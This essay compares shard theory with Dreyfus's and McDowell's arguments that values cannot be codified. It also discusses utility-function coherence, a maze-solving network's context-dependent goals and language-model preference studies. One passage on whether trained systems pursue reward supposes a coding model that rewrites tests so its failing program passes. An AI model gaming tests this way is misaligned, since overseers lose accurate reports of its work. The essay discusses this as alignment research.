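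Polanyi also thought people rely on many details without attending to them. Someone feeling her way through a dark room with a stick notices the wall her stick touches. She relies on the pressure against her palm, but if she concentrates on that pressure, she is likely to lose track of the wall. Polanyi thought people use words in much the same way. Similarly, a good host may be able to tell from a guest's posture and tone of voice that he wants to leave, without being able to say which details she relied on.

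All of this is compatible with people following rules without knowing it. Polanyi himself wrote that children learning to speak use ingenious rules they are unaware of. Dreyfus objected that this defeated Polanyi's own point, since a programmer could hope to discover the rules and write them down.

### The regress of rules

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) argues that people cannot act on rules alone. Suppose a hospital tells its nurses to be gentle with anxious patients. A nurse has to tell who is anxious, so the hospital adds that anxious patients talk fast. Now she has to decide what counts as fast for this patient, who may come from a family of fast talkers. The hospital could add a rule about that, but she would have to apply the new rule too. If applying a rule always required another rule, she could never begin, so at some point she must see what a rule requires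 without another rule to guide her.

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, discusses Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, and then continues with 1004 and 1008. He insists that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits the rule his teacher had in mind, by which the *n*th number is 2*n*. But it also fits this one:

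$$f(n) = \begin{cases} 2n & \text{if } n \le 500 \\ 4n - 1000 & \text{if } n > 500 \end{cases}$$

More examples would not solve the problem, because another rule could fit them all and still diverge later. Hearing the pupil say "I'm adding 2 each time" would not help either, since he might understand those words in his own way.

McDowell thinks a teacher is right to be confident that a normal pupil will write 1002. Following the philosopher Stanley Cavell, he thinks this confidence rests on people's shared sense of what is similar to what. He objects to a popular explanation of it, that understanding the rule is a mechanism in the pupil's mind that produces the correct answers. The teacher's only evidence for such a mechanism is what the pupil has said and done so far, and that was already her evidence for what he will write next.

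A computer can add 2 without any regress, because its circuits carry out the instruction without interpreting it. Dreyfus responds that if some rules can take effect without further instructions, then orderly behaviour need not always come from following instructions, and there is no longer a general reason to think that a skilled person is following unconscious ones. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that hidden rules *must* exist, but it leaves open whether they do.

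### When is it kind to be blunt?

McDowell writes mainly about virtue. He describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. Kindness takes more than a tendency to spare people's feelings, because sometimes the most important fact is that somebody has a right to something, even if respecting that right will upset someone else. A kind person has to be able to recognise this, so kindness cannot be fully separated from fairness. McDowell concludes that the virtues are aspects of a single ability to see what to do.

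He claims that virtue is uncodifiable, meaning that no set of general principles captures what people know through this ability. He rejects the view that a good person's judgements follow from a principle plus the facts of the case, as the conclusion of a proof follows from its premises.

The question of when kindness requires bluntness, which is not McDowell's own example, shows the difficulty. A woman asks a friend what he thinks of her plan to open a café, and he thinks it will fail. He might try to work out a rule for what to say:

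| Rule | A case in which it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Don't say anything that will hurt her. | She is about to spend all her savings on the café. |
| Be blunt if the truth could prevent serious harm. | She has already spent the money and opens tomorrow. The truth might have saved her last month, but now it would only make her first day harder. |
| Be blunt if the truth could still prevent serious harm. | She has a month to decide, and her father died this morning. |
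| Be blunt if the truth could still prevent serious harm, but wait if she is grieving. | Her brother, who trusts her friend's judgement, will guarantee her loan this afternoon unless someone warns them. |

The friend could add a rule about the brother. But he recognised each exception before he had a rule for it, and he will probably recognise the next one the same way. He also has to judge what counts as serious harm and how long to wait. McDowell thinks that however carefully people draw up such a code, applying it mechanically will sometimes seem wrong to them, even though they haven't changed their minds about what matters.

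The failure of four rules doesn't prove that a longer one would fail. McDowell says only that codification should seem quite implausible to an unprejudiced eye. The prejudice he has in mind is the assumption that consistent judgement has to come from a formula, and he uses Wittgenstein's example to remove it.

A defender of rules could make the weaker claim that each rule names a consideration that always counts for or against an action, such as the fact that a remark would hurt, and that the friend adds up these considerations. A utility function with several terms works like this. McDowell denies that people could rank their concerns in advance, even with a separate ranking for each type of situation. He also thinks that weighing is often the wrong description. When a brave person sees that she has to face a danger, he says, her reason for facing it "silences" the danger as a reason to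 run away, so that there is nothing left to outweigh. Someone who has to overcome an inclination to run shows self-control, which Aristotle distinguished from virtue.

For example, a self-controlled person might score helping at +10 and the danger at −4, then act on the total of +6. The brave person's total would not include the −4. Both stay and help, so a record of their choices would not show the difference. However, McDowell accepts that the size of a danger affects whether courage requires someone to face it. Something like weighing may therefore take place before any reason stops counting.

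McDowell offers a different account of how concerns lead to action. Suppose someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend. His concern for his friends and his awareness that this one is in trouble are enough to make sense of what he did, but they would make equally good sense of someone who comforted a friend while thinking that he ought to be elsewhere. McDowell says that to explain why a good person acted on this concern and not another, one has to understand why the friend's trouble stood out for him. The man who notices the obituary before a horse race has a similar ability to notice what is relevant, though his interest is in winning money. On this view, a person's values show in what they notice, and another person can understand those values only by learning to see situations in a similar way.

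### Could experts be following rules they cannot report?

Native speakers of English know that "a big red bus" sounds right and "a red big bus" sounds wrong. Most can't state the rule, but linguists can. A kind person's judgements might likewise follow a complicated rule that nobody has discovered yet. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, made a related point in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), where he accused Dreyfus of concluding that no algorithm could work because Dreyfus himself couldn't imagine how one would.

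Dreyfus replies that people know what it is like to follow rules, because they do it when learning a skill such as bidding in bridge. Most of the time, they are not aware of following any. Anyone who claims that people are following rules unconsciously needs evidence, and in 1972 Dreyfus thought there was none. Behaviour can also fit a rule that plays no part in producing it, as a planet's orbit fits an equation that the planet does not solve. In a later paper on the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus suggests that people store skills as dispositions to respond to situations rather than as representations in the mind.

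In *Closing the Gap*, Kelly (2005) discusses a principle of John Searle's that would support this reply. Searle holds that an unconscious mental state must be one that could in principle become conscious. If he is right, a rule that no expert could ever become aware of is not in the expert's mind, whatever happens in the brain. But Papert could agree not to call the rule mental and still say that the brain carries it out.

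In reply, McDowell considers how children learn to be kind. They get a few examples and some talk about why this or that was the right thing to do, and then deal sensibly with situations they have never met. He agrees that this is remarkable, but thinks it would be even more so if the child had to guess a hidden formula, which no adult can state, from the same few examples. He prefers to say that teaching changes which situations strike the child as alike, and that it can do this because people share a nature and a way of life. This describes the child's achievement but doesn't fully explain it, because it leaves out how a few examples can change a child's sense of similarity. A theory of learning might explain that without mentioning a formula.

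Dreyfus and McDowell can both accept that the brain obeys physical laws. Dreyfus accepts that the nervous system, as a physical object, must in principle have a mathematical description, and McDowell accepts that a physiological mechanism could give scientists good grounds for predicting what someone will do. So it may be possible to write down everything about a kind person's brain, and a computer running that description might behave kindly. But they claim that nobody can write kindness down in the terms people use to give reasons, such as harm, honesty or what a friend needs. Designers usually hope to write a machine's objective in those same terms.

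### The Dreyfus–McDowell debate

Dreyfus and McDowell both thought that good practical judgement responds to the particular situation without applying a general code, but they spent years arguing about whether skilled action involves concepts.

Dan Zahavi explains in *Mindedness mindlessness and first person authority* that Dreyfus used his 2005 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association to accuse McDowell of believing in a "Myth of the Mental", the idea that everything people can make sense of is conceptual. Dreyfus wanted to leave room for bodily skills that adults share with infants and higher animals. Zahavi questions Dreyfus's claim that earlier phenomenologists shared his view.

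McDowell replied that he had never thought of concepts as detached from action. He held that an adult's conceptual abilities are at work even in unreflective perception and movement, and that a person can act for a reason without stopping to think about it, as long as she could. Dreyfus admitted that he had misread McDowell twice, first by assuming that concepts must be general and then by assuming that McDowell regarded the mind as detached from activity. Cheng's *Self, Action, and Passivity* describes how Dreyfus changed his objection during the exchange. He first contrasted detached rule-following with coping that responds to the situation, but by the end he was contrasting coping with being a subject at all.

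The later objection relies on a description of absorbed activity. Dreyfus says that when people leave a room, their hand adjusts to the shape of the doorknob without their seeing it *as* a doorknob. He also recalls a chess grandmaster who said that, under extreme time pressure, he sometimes found his arm making a move before he had taken in the position. Dreyfus argues that experts are not always monitoring what they do, because paying attention to it usually makes them worse. He adds that having an ability is different from using it, so people who can think about doorknobs don't have to be doing so, even implicitly, whenever they open a door.

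The chess example is less secure than Dreyfus thought. Barbara Montero argues in *Chess and the conscious mind* that players deliberate consciously even in games where each side has one minute for all its moves. The evidence includes two small studies of chess players and the players' own reports. Montero thinks this counts against McDowell as well as Dreyfus. We can't conclude much about how people use doorknobs from small studies of chess, but moral judgement is probably closer to chess, since people often stop to think about what to say to a friend.

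For McDowell, the friend who warned the woman about her café was responding to reasons even if he spoke without thinking, so we can ask him why he did it and expect his answer to describe what moved him. On Dreyfus's view, if he was fully absorbed in the conversation, any reasons he gives afterwards use concepts to describe a response that did not involve concepts at the time. *In the Beginning was the Word* (Bergamin, 2016) defends a position between the two. Bergamin agrees with Dreyfus that coping is direct and that people have to translate it before they can reason about it, but thinks Dreyfus underestimates how much language has already shaped it. On this account, human coping is "post-conceptual". People who grew up with words like "tactless" and "betrayal" can respond to a tactless remark as directly as an animal responds to its surroundings, though they could not have done so before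 they learned to talk.

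## Does shard theory concede the critique of utility functions?

Pope and Turner accept the critics' main negative claim, that people's actions don't come from a fixed ranking of outcomes. Their evidence includes the shopper who avoids the sweets aisle. In the discussion following their 2022 post, a proponent of shard theory also explicitly rejected the idea that people secretly have "true preferences" or "utility functions".

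But Pope and Turner argue from rewards and circuits, while Dreyfus and McDowell argue from what it takes to understand a situation. The two sides can therefore accept the same sentence but mean different things by it.

### Five claims side by side

The pairings in this table are inferences, because neither side discusses the other.

| Claim about values | Shard theory | Practice-based philosophers | Is the agreement real? |
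|---|---|---|---|
| They depend on the situation | The inputs to a circuit determine which shards are active | What stands out depends on how a person understands the situation | Yes, but "situation" means different things |
| Nobody can list them | There are too many contexts to check | No list would settle every new case | Mostly verbal |
| People learn them through involvement | Reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it | Examples and correction change which cases strike the learner as alike | Yes about the route, no about what the learner ends up with |
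| They concern things in the world, not inner reward | The baby wants juice, not sugar reward | A kind person helps because her friend is in trouble | Yes |
| They have no fixed ranking on one scale | The strength of each bid changes with the context | One reason can silence another | Yes about the ranking, doubtful about the scale |

Shard theory is closest to McDowell's account on inner reward. Pope and Turner say that the taste of sugar builds the juice-shard, but that the baby then wants the juice itself. McDowell holds that an action does not count as kind if the person needed some further incentive, such as a good reputation. Both accounts separate the cause of a motive from what the motive is about. They differ over what someone can be mistaken about. The baby can be wrong about where the juice is, but nothing in shard theory would make wanting juice a mistake. McDowell's kind person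 can be wrong about what kindness requires, which is why he calls her ability a form of knowledge.

The same difference affects the word "situation". Suppose a dinner guest is exhausted and wants to go home, but his host hasn't noticed. McDowell can say that the situation calls for her to end the evening and that she has missed this. In shard theory, her context consists only of what reaches her circuits, and the guest's exhaustion hasn't. A shard theorist can predict that she will pour more coffee, but has to bring in another standpoint, such as what she would think if she knew, to say that she has missed something that matters.

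Both sides reject the idea that people learn kindness by first acquiring a definition and then applying it. But an outsider can understand a juice-shard without sharing the baby's outlook, much as anyone can understand hunger. McDowell considers whether the concerns behind virtuous actions might all be like hunger, each intelligible on its own, and finds this highly implausible. He thinks an observer has to share, or at least comprehend, the virtuous person's way of seeing situations before her actions look consistent.

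The agreement about scales is harder to judge. Bids vary with context, but in any one context they still compete, which sounds like the weighing that McDowell wanted to replace with silencing. Shard theory has some room for silencing, because a shard can be inactive. A self-controlled person's fear might bid against helping, while a brave person's fear bids 0. But a drunk man who wanders into danger would also have a fear-shard bidding 0, and he isn't brave. The brave person has recognized the danger and judged that it gives her no reason to run. A shard theorist would need to locate that difference in how each person's fear became inactive.

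### Too long to write down, or impossible?

Pope and Turner think nobody can list their values because nobody can consult every shard in every context. Suppose that 100 yes-or-no features of a context affect a woman's shards, such as whether she is tired and whether a friend is present. That makes

$$2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$$

possible contexts. A researcher who tested a million of them every second would need about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> years, roughly three million times the age of the universe. Even so, her brain would respond in some way to each context. A complete table of her responses therefore exists in principle, although nobody will ever compile it.

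McDowell's claim is that even the complete table would not settle what kindness requires of her.

Chess shows how Pope and Turner could be right and McDowell wrong. In every position, the rules determine whether each move leads to a win, a loss or a draw if both sides then play perfectly. There are more than 10<sup>40</sup> legal positions, so nobody could write out the best moves for all of them. But someone who had a complete table of them would know everything about which moves are best. If values are like this, the only obstacle to listing them is the length of the list.

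A complete list of what someone would do can also leave open whether those actions would be kind. Imagine a man so sheltered that he will face only twenty situations that call for kindness. A psychologist could list in an afternoon what he would do in each. According to one entry, he would tell his sister an hour before her audition that her singing is awful, but the list doesn't settle whether that would be kind.

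A shard theorist might add the man's second thoughts to the table. If he would regret the remark, the psychologist could mark it as a mistake. But he might regret it only because his sister cried, even though she badly needed to know. Or he might be too callous to regret it at all. The psychologist needs a way to decide which of his regrets to trust, and if she tries to write that down, she is again trying to codify kindness. The philosopher Saul Kripke made an argument of this kind about arithmetic famous in 1982. People are disposed to make certain mistakes when they add, so their dispositions alone can't determine what they mean by "plus".

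"Wittgenstein on Following a Rule" (McDowell, 1984) begins with the natural idea that learning what a word means obliges a person to use it in some ways and not others. People can fail to meet an obligation, whereas a disposition is just what they tend to do. "Virtue and Reason" had already illustrated this gap with a pupil who is adding 2, reaches 1000 and correctly writes 1002 and 1004, but feels cut off from what he is doing. It no longer seems to him that he is going on in the same way, and habit seems to have taken over from his reason. A table of what he writes would not show this change. A shard theorist could reply that the table should also include the pupil's inner states, which would weaken the example somewhat, but this reply does not explain how a person can use a word wrongly if its meaning is only a matter of disposition.

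Adding everyone else's dispositions doesn't solve the problem either. In *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground*, McGinn explains that McDowell rejects the view that how people in a community are inclined to respond determines what is correct in a new case. For example, a whole village can be inclined to call a cruel joke harmless and still be wrong.

McDowell's opponents can deny that there is any fact about what kindness requires beyond how people with certain feelings and upbringings respond. McDowell discusses a view like this near the end of "Virtue and Reason", suspects that it comes from an exaggerated respect for science, and admits that he can't deal with it properly there. So he has not shown that the table leaves something out, only that anyone who says it doesn't must give up the ordinary thought that everyone might be getting a case wrong.

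Pope and Turner seem committed, at least on paper, to giving up the distinction between how people respond and which responses are right, because they define values as contextual influences on decisions. On that definition, a complete record of those influences would also be a complete record of a person's values. They could drop the definition and keep nearly all of their account of learning. That account would still explain how people come to respond as they do, but leave open which responses are right.

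### Does everyone maximise something?

An economist could object that both sides are attacking a claim nobody can deny. Suppose Ruth turns down wine at lunch with a client, accepts it at dinner with an old friend, and doesn't drink when she is alone at home. It looks as though the value she places on wine changes with the context. But the following function describes her perfectly:

| Context | Ruth's choice | Utility of wine | Utility of no wine |
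|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch with a client | No wine | 0 | 1 |
| Dinner with an old friend | Wine | 1 | 0 |
| Evening alone | No wine | 0 | 1 |

In every context Ruth picks the option with the higher number. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe that works for any agent whatsoever. If *h* is everything that has happened so far and *a* is an action, then

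$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent would do } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A utility function can assign 1 to whatever the agent does at each step and less to any other behaviour. Under that function, the agent maximises utility whether it acts on shards, treats some reasons as silenced or makes a tactful remark to a friend.

The problem is that the recipe can fit any pattern of choice. With two options in three contexts, there are 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 possible patterns, and the recipe supplies a function for each, so saying that Ruth maximises some function of this kind rules out none of them. By contrast, a function that gives wine the same number in every context allows only two patterns (ignoring ties), always drinking and never drinking, and Ruth fits neither.

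Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not empty in this way, because most of its axioms are about gambles. They restrict how a person's choice between two risky options can relate to her other choices. Shah points out that if an observer knows for certain what follows from each action, almost none of these restrictions apply. Preferences must still be transitive, so someone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. An observer who sees a single history can always satisfy this requirement by ranking that history above all others.

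How substantial the claim is depends on what counts as an outcome. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* sums up one version of the case for utility functions as the advice that, whatever people care about, they do best to assign it consistent numbers and maximise the expected sum. This advice is substantial if the outcomes are things like money and health, but nobody can fail to follow it if "wine on this particular Tuesday, after exactly this conversation" counts as a separate outcome.

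The best reply to the economist is that a utility function is worth using only if it helps predict something. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's recipe and applies this test to a robot that only twitches. One computer program could predict the robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and select the one that maximises a function rigged in favour of twitching. The second program is much longer and predicts no better. A utility function is more useful for predicting a chess program, since working out what would win is usually far easier than tracing the code by hand.

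Ruth's table fails the same test, because it gives no prediction for a fourth context. A more compact function might subtract 1 for drinking wine and add 3 for sharing it with a friend. Wine then scores −1, +2 and −1 in the three contexts, which matches her choices, and the function also predicts that she will drink at a picnic with a friend. This function could be wrong, because one with a bonus for restaurants, whoever is there, fits the three choices equally well. The economist's evidence fits several rules, as the teacher's did when the pupil wrote 2, 4, 6, 8, but seeing whether Ruth drinks at lunch with her friend at home would help to decide between them.

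*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the idea of prediction precise. The method takes a utility function, assumes that the agent maximises it noisily with the best-fitting value of β, and measures how much better this predicts the agent's behaviour than random guessing. Random guesses about Ruth's three choices leave three bits of uncertainty. With one fixed number for wine, the best an observer can do is give her a one-in-three chance of drinking each time, which leaves

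$$-\log_2 \tfrac{1}{3} - 2\log_2 \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 2.75 \text{ bits.}$$

The fixed number is barely better than a coin toss. The function that includes friends removes nearly all the uncertainty when β is large, but so does the rigged table. An observer therefore also has to limit what the function may depend on, or test it on new cases.

Shard theory and practice-based accounts both claim that no compact function that is stable across contexts predicts what a person does. This claim could be false, so the dispute over it is substantive.

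Shard theorists have to pass the same test. If they can propose a new shard for every context, their account becomes another version of Ruth's table. Unlike the economist, they require each shard to have grown out of past reward, but that constraint only helps if somebody can check the history.

The total of all the bids generally does not work as a utility function, even if bids simply add up. The shopper in the supermarket avoids the aisle although buying sweets there would bring the highest total. The totals predict each choice at the moment she makes it, but they do not describe a goal she pursues across the trip. An economist could account for her avoiding the aisle by adding a penalty for resisting temptation, but that is justified only if the same penalty also predicts what she does in other shops.

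Compactness has its own weaknesses as a test. Shah replied to the *Comment* that many people without technical training predict their laptops best by treating them as pursuing goals, and that this is no reason to fear the laptops. The best model depends partly on who is predicting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a more serious problem. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that even a preference for simple models cannot distinguish a person who maximises a function from one who minimises its negative. Ruth might like wine with friends and choose well, or hate it and choose as badly as possible. Both explanations fit her behaviour, and they are about equally short. So a compact function may predict her behaviour very well without showing what she values.

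A utility function rigged to match a kind person's choices would not threaten McDowell's view. Anyone can define a function that scores 1 for whatever a kind person would do and 0 for everything else, but to score a new case they would have to ask a kind person what to do.

### Who had the idea first?

Pope and Turner started from predictive processing and reinforcement learning, and don't seem to have taken their view from the philosophers. In *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022), written with feedback from both, David Udell describes shard theory as simply applying "the modern ML lens" to the question of how values are learned. Pope and Turner didn't concede the critique in the historical sense, because they weren't replying to Dreyfus or McDowell.

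Shard theorists may still have settled part of the argument. Their account of how learning works might persuade someone who distrusts descriptions of everyday experience, and it would count against preferentism whether or not they had read the critiques of it. If they reached their account independently, it supports those critiques more strongly.

How much it adds depends on where Pope and Turner's ideas came from. One critic in the alignment community wrote that most of shard theory's claims are true or nearly true, but that almost none of the true ones are original. The critic said they had already appeared in work on predictive processing, the related theory of active inference, and models of the mind as many agents. The critic thought the new claims were mostly confused, including the one about what genes can't specify, and that the new vocabulary made the older research harder to find.

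A good deal of evidence supports the charge. A reader of the 2022 post noticed that Stephan Guyenet's book *The Hungry Brain* describes how a lamprey, a parasitic fish, decides what to do. Regions of its brain send competing "bids" for actions such as fleeing or mating, and a structure called the striatum selects the strongest. Behavioural economists had long argued that people construct their preferences when they have to choose, rather than looking up a ranking. *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (2024) finds that the theory resembles conditioning, a kind of learning that psychologists have studied in animals for more than a century.

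Shard theory's defenders have a reasonable answer to at least one of these comparisons. Another reader compared the theory to a paper by the economist Douglas Bernheim, who also rejects hidden true preferences. The proponent who replied agreed about the overlap, but said that Bernheim looks for contexts in which people choose with good information and infers their preferences from those, while shard theory tries to predict which circuits will form. The aims do differ, but predicting circuits requires more detail than Pope and Turner had provided.

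The criticism doesn't make shard theory less likely to be true, but it does mean the theory gives the philosophers less independent support. If Pope and Turner mostly restated what neuroscientists and economists had already found, their agreement with Dreyfus should not count as a further discovery. Some of the older work may even have been influenced by phenomenology. Andy Clark, a philosopher who writes about predictive processing, called a 1997 book *Being There*, which echoes Heidegger's term for human existence.

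Pope and Turner would also have found an objection to their own view by reading the philosophers. In 1979, McDowell wrote that a conception of how to live is "not simply an unorganized collection of propensities to act". Several concerns may bear on the same situation, and a person who lives by such a conception has to act on the right one. Pope and Turner can answer that shards are organised, because learning favours a planner that settles on one course of action. This explains why a baby choosing between juice and a friendly adult settles on one, but not what would make one choice better than the other, beyond the fact that similar choices have led to reward.

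## Do trained networks and people have context-dependent values?

Shard theorists and practice-based philosophers both expect that no compact, stable function will predict what a person does. Trained networks are easier to test than people because researchers can choose the rewards, move the goal and then examine the network's internals.

### Cheese in the corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran the first direct test in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Turner supervised the project, and Grietzer later wrote about virtue ethics for AI systems. The researchers studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that a team led by Lauro Langosco had trained to solve mazes. The network received a small picture of a maze containing a piece of cheese, and could move in four directions or stay put. Reaching the cheese ended the episode and gave a reward of 10. In all 100,000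 training mazes, the cheese was in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

During training, going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner were nearly the same thing. Mini and colleagues separated the two by testing the network in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. In some mazes the network went to the cheese, and in others it headed for the corner instead. They analysed 5,239 mazes that had a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these.

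They then tried to predict which way it would go, using logistic regression on three distances:

$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b - w_1 d_1 - w_2 d_2 - w_3 d_3)}}$$

Here *d*<sub>1</sub> is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, *d*<sub>2</sub> is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and *d*<sub>3</sub> is the straight-line distance between the same two points. All three weights were positive, so the network was less likely to go for cheese that was further away in any of these senses. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, so using the three distances removes a bit over a third of the errors.

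Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. But a fixed utility function can also send an agent to different places in different mazes. Suppose the cheese is worth 10, the corner is worth 8 and each step costs 1:

| Maze | Steps to cheese | Steps to corner | Utility of cheese | Utility of corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

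This agent goes to the cheese in maze A and to the corner in maze B without any change in its values, so the effect of walking distance is not evidence for shards. The effects of the two straight-line distances are more interesting, because walls make straight-line distance a poor guide to how long a route is.

Mini and colleagues emphasise *d*<sub>3</sub> and suggest that seeing cheese nearby activates the network's pursuit of it, even when the path is long. This would fit shard theory very well, but the evidence is thin. Removing *d*<sub>3</sub> from the regression lowers its accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. Mini and colleagues also ran the regression on 13 networks that differed in where the cheese had been during training, and the effect of *d*<sub>3</sub> was absent in three and reversed in a fourth.

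The distance from the cheese to the corner is better evidence. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9%, and its effect had the same sign in all 13 networks. Cheese near the corner resembles the cheese the network found in training, so a shard theorist has a reason to expect it to attract the network more strongly. An economist could say that the network values cheese more when it is near the corner, but would have to infer this from the results.

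Two other networks in the same family give the clearest sign that past reward matters. Langosco's team had trained one with the cheese always in the top-right corner square, and the other with the cheese always in the two-by-two block around that corner. Neither went for cheese outside the top-right region. A network apparently had to find cheese in a wider range of places before it would pursue cheese elsewhere.

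### Editing one number

About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. By looking at these grids, the researchers found 11 channels whose activity tracked the cheese's location. To check this, they replaced the activity in those channels with activity recorded in a different maze. When the cheese was in a different location in that maze, the network's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same location, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore carry mainly the cheese's location, but also something else.

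The researchers then set a single number in one channel to 5.5, out of 32,768 numbers in that layer. The network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route to the target square. Across all squares of 13-by-13 mazes, this measure averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

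These figures are probabilities per move, not the chance of arriving. At 0.647 per move, the network would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only 0.647<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.3% of the time. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other circuits that respond to cheese.

It's also unclear whether the researchers had changed the network's values. In another experiment, they recorded the layer's activity with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference while the network ran. The network mostly stopped going to the cheese, but in many mazes it behaved just as it did when there was no cheese. Adding the difference instead had no effect on how often it went to the cheese. The subtraction may have kept the network from detecting the cheese without changing its values. Similarly, the 11 channels may pass the cheese's location to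 the rest of the network, while other circuits make it go there.

In a similar experiment with the corner, the effect looks more like a change in motivation. Adding a "top-right" pattern made the network more likely to go all the way into the corner, though subtracting the pattern did not make the network less likely to go there.

When discussing the results, Turner said he thought the team had found the shards it was looking for. I would make a weaker claim if a shard has to be the circuit that drives the behavior, but the report's terms allow a looser reading.

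The experiment does show that the network represents one goal and that researchers can partly redirect this representation. Turner added that a careful judgement of how much the theory had helped would depend on the predictions he registered in advance.

The study shows that training with reward can produce a system without a single fixed target. But this network had only two obvious things to pursue, and it could not think about its own future behaviour, as the shopper does when she avoids the sweets aisle. A more capable system might notice that its goals conflict and settle on a consistent trade-off between them.

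### Do language models become more coherent?

There is some evidence that language models' preferences become more coherent as the models grow larger. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found this by eliciting preferences from models and computing utilities that fit them. They describe the result as emergent value systems that go beyond repeating biases in the training data. They also examined whether the models treat gambles as expected utility theory requires, and whether the networks represent utilities internally.

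Coherence of this kind is very unlikely to arise by chance. If a model compares every pair among ten outcomes, it makes 45 comparisons, which allow 2<sup>45</sup> ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> possible sets of answers. Only 10! ≈ 3.6 million of them fit a ranking from best to worst, so a model that answered at random would produce a ranking about once in ten million attempts. Shah's recipe for a utility function fits any behaviour, so it doesn't explain why a model's answers would form a ranking.

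The finding counts against a simple version of shard theory in which every question activates a different set of influences with no overall order. But a model can have one consistent ranking in one setting and a different one in another. To find out whether a model's ranking changes this way, researchers have to ask the same questions in different words, or partway through different conversations, and compare the answers.

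Averaging the answers would hide the difference. Suppose a model prefers funding a clinic to restoring an archive 90% of the time when the question comes on its own, but only 30% of the time after a long conversation with an archivist. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the difference in utility between the two options is

$$U(\text{clinic}) - U(\text{archive}) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This gives 2.20 in the first setting and −0.85 in the second. If a researcher pools equal numbers of answers from both, the model chooses the clinic 60% of the time and the difference is 0.41. That difference corresponds to a mild preference for the clinic, but the model does not have that mild preference in either setting.

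So greater coherence does not show that a model's values are stable across contexts, but it does give us less reason to assume that large models will resemble the maze network. *Utility Engineering* dates from February 2025, and models have become much more capable since then.

### Do trained systems pursue reward itself?

The maze network is limited evidence for Turner's claim that trained systems do not usually end up pursuing reward. Only the cheese gave reward, yet the network often went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. It might still have been pursuing reward and looking in the wrong place, but that seems unlikely, since nothing in its picture of the maze represented reward. For the same reason, the experiment is weak evidence about a language model that has read about how its developers train it.

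Observing a language model exploit a flaw in its training would not settle the question either. A coding model that can't fix a bug might rewrite the tests so that its program passes. It might do this to get reward, or because training strengthened a habit of getting tests to pass. A better experiment would tell the model that the graders will reward an honest admission of failure. A model that sought reward and believed this would admit that it had failed, while a model with the habit might rewrite the tests anyway. If the model did admit failure, the researchers would still need to rule out that it was just following a hint about what they wanted.

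The evidence from people is mixed. In the discussion of his critique, Miller pointed out that billions of people spend hours a day on social media, television and video games, and that some become addicted to fentanyl. He thought shard theory had to explain why people exploit their own reward systems so readily. A reader replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever had wires put in their brain for fun, although many people know it might be extremely pleasant.

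Shard theory is consistent with both observations. Someone who watches television all evening may care about the story, and a person who has never tried a wire has no shard for it. Once they have tried it, the reward should strengthen whatever led to it. This fits an experiment in which rats kept pressing a lever that stimulated part of their brains, ignoring food and water, until they were exhausted. The theory therefore predicts that people will avoid a wire before trying it and want it badly afterwards, much as many people do with addictive drugs.

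### If people learn their values, why are values heritable?

Miller's main objection is that genes seem to influence far more than a few simple rewards. In *The heritability of human values*, he cites a 2015 review of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs. The average heritability was 49%, and the family that twins grew up in usually made little difference. Miller puts the heritability of political values at about 40%, and says moral and religious attitudes are also heritable.

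A simple way to estimate heritability compares identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If the correlations between twins are *r*<sub>I</sub> and *r*<sub>F</sub>, then heritability *h*<sup>2</sup> and the effect of a shared family environment *c*<sup>2</sup> are

$$h^2 = 2(r_I - r_F), \qquad c^2 = 2r_F - r_I$$

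For example, if political attitudes correlate at 0.45 in identical twins and 0.25 in fraternal twins, heritability is 0.40 and the family effect is 0.05. The method assumes, among other things, that families and friends don't treat identical twins more alike in ways that affect their politics.

Pope replied that shard theory doesn't predict any particular level of heritability, since people can inherit different reward circuits. He gave the example of domesticated foxes, which breeders could not have produced if foxes' reward circuits did not already vary. Suppose two identical twins both find new experiences unusually rewarding. Even if they grow up in different homes, both will probably seek out novelty, and reward will strengthen similar shards. A twin study would count the resulting values as heritable, although neither twin was born with them.

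Turner made a similar point about mathematics. Mathematical ability is heritable, but evolution is unlikely to have built circuits for algebra. Genes may instead affect how well certain brain regions learn.

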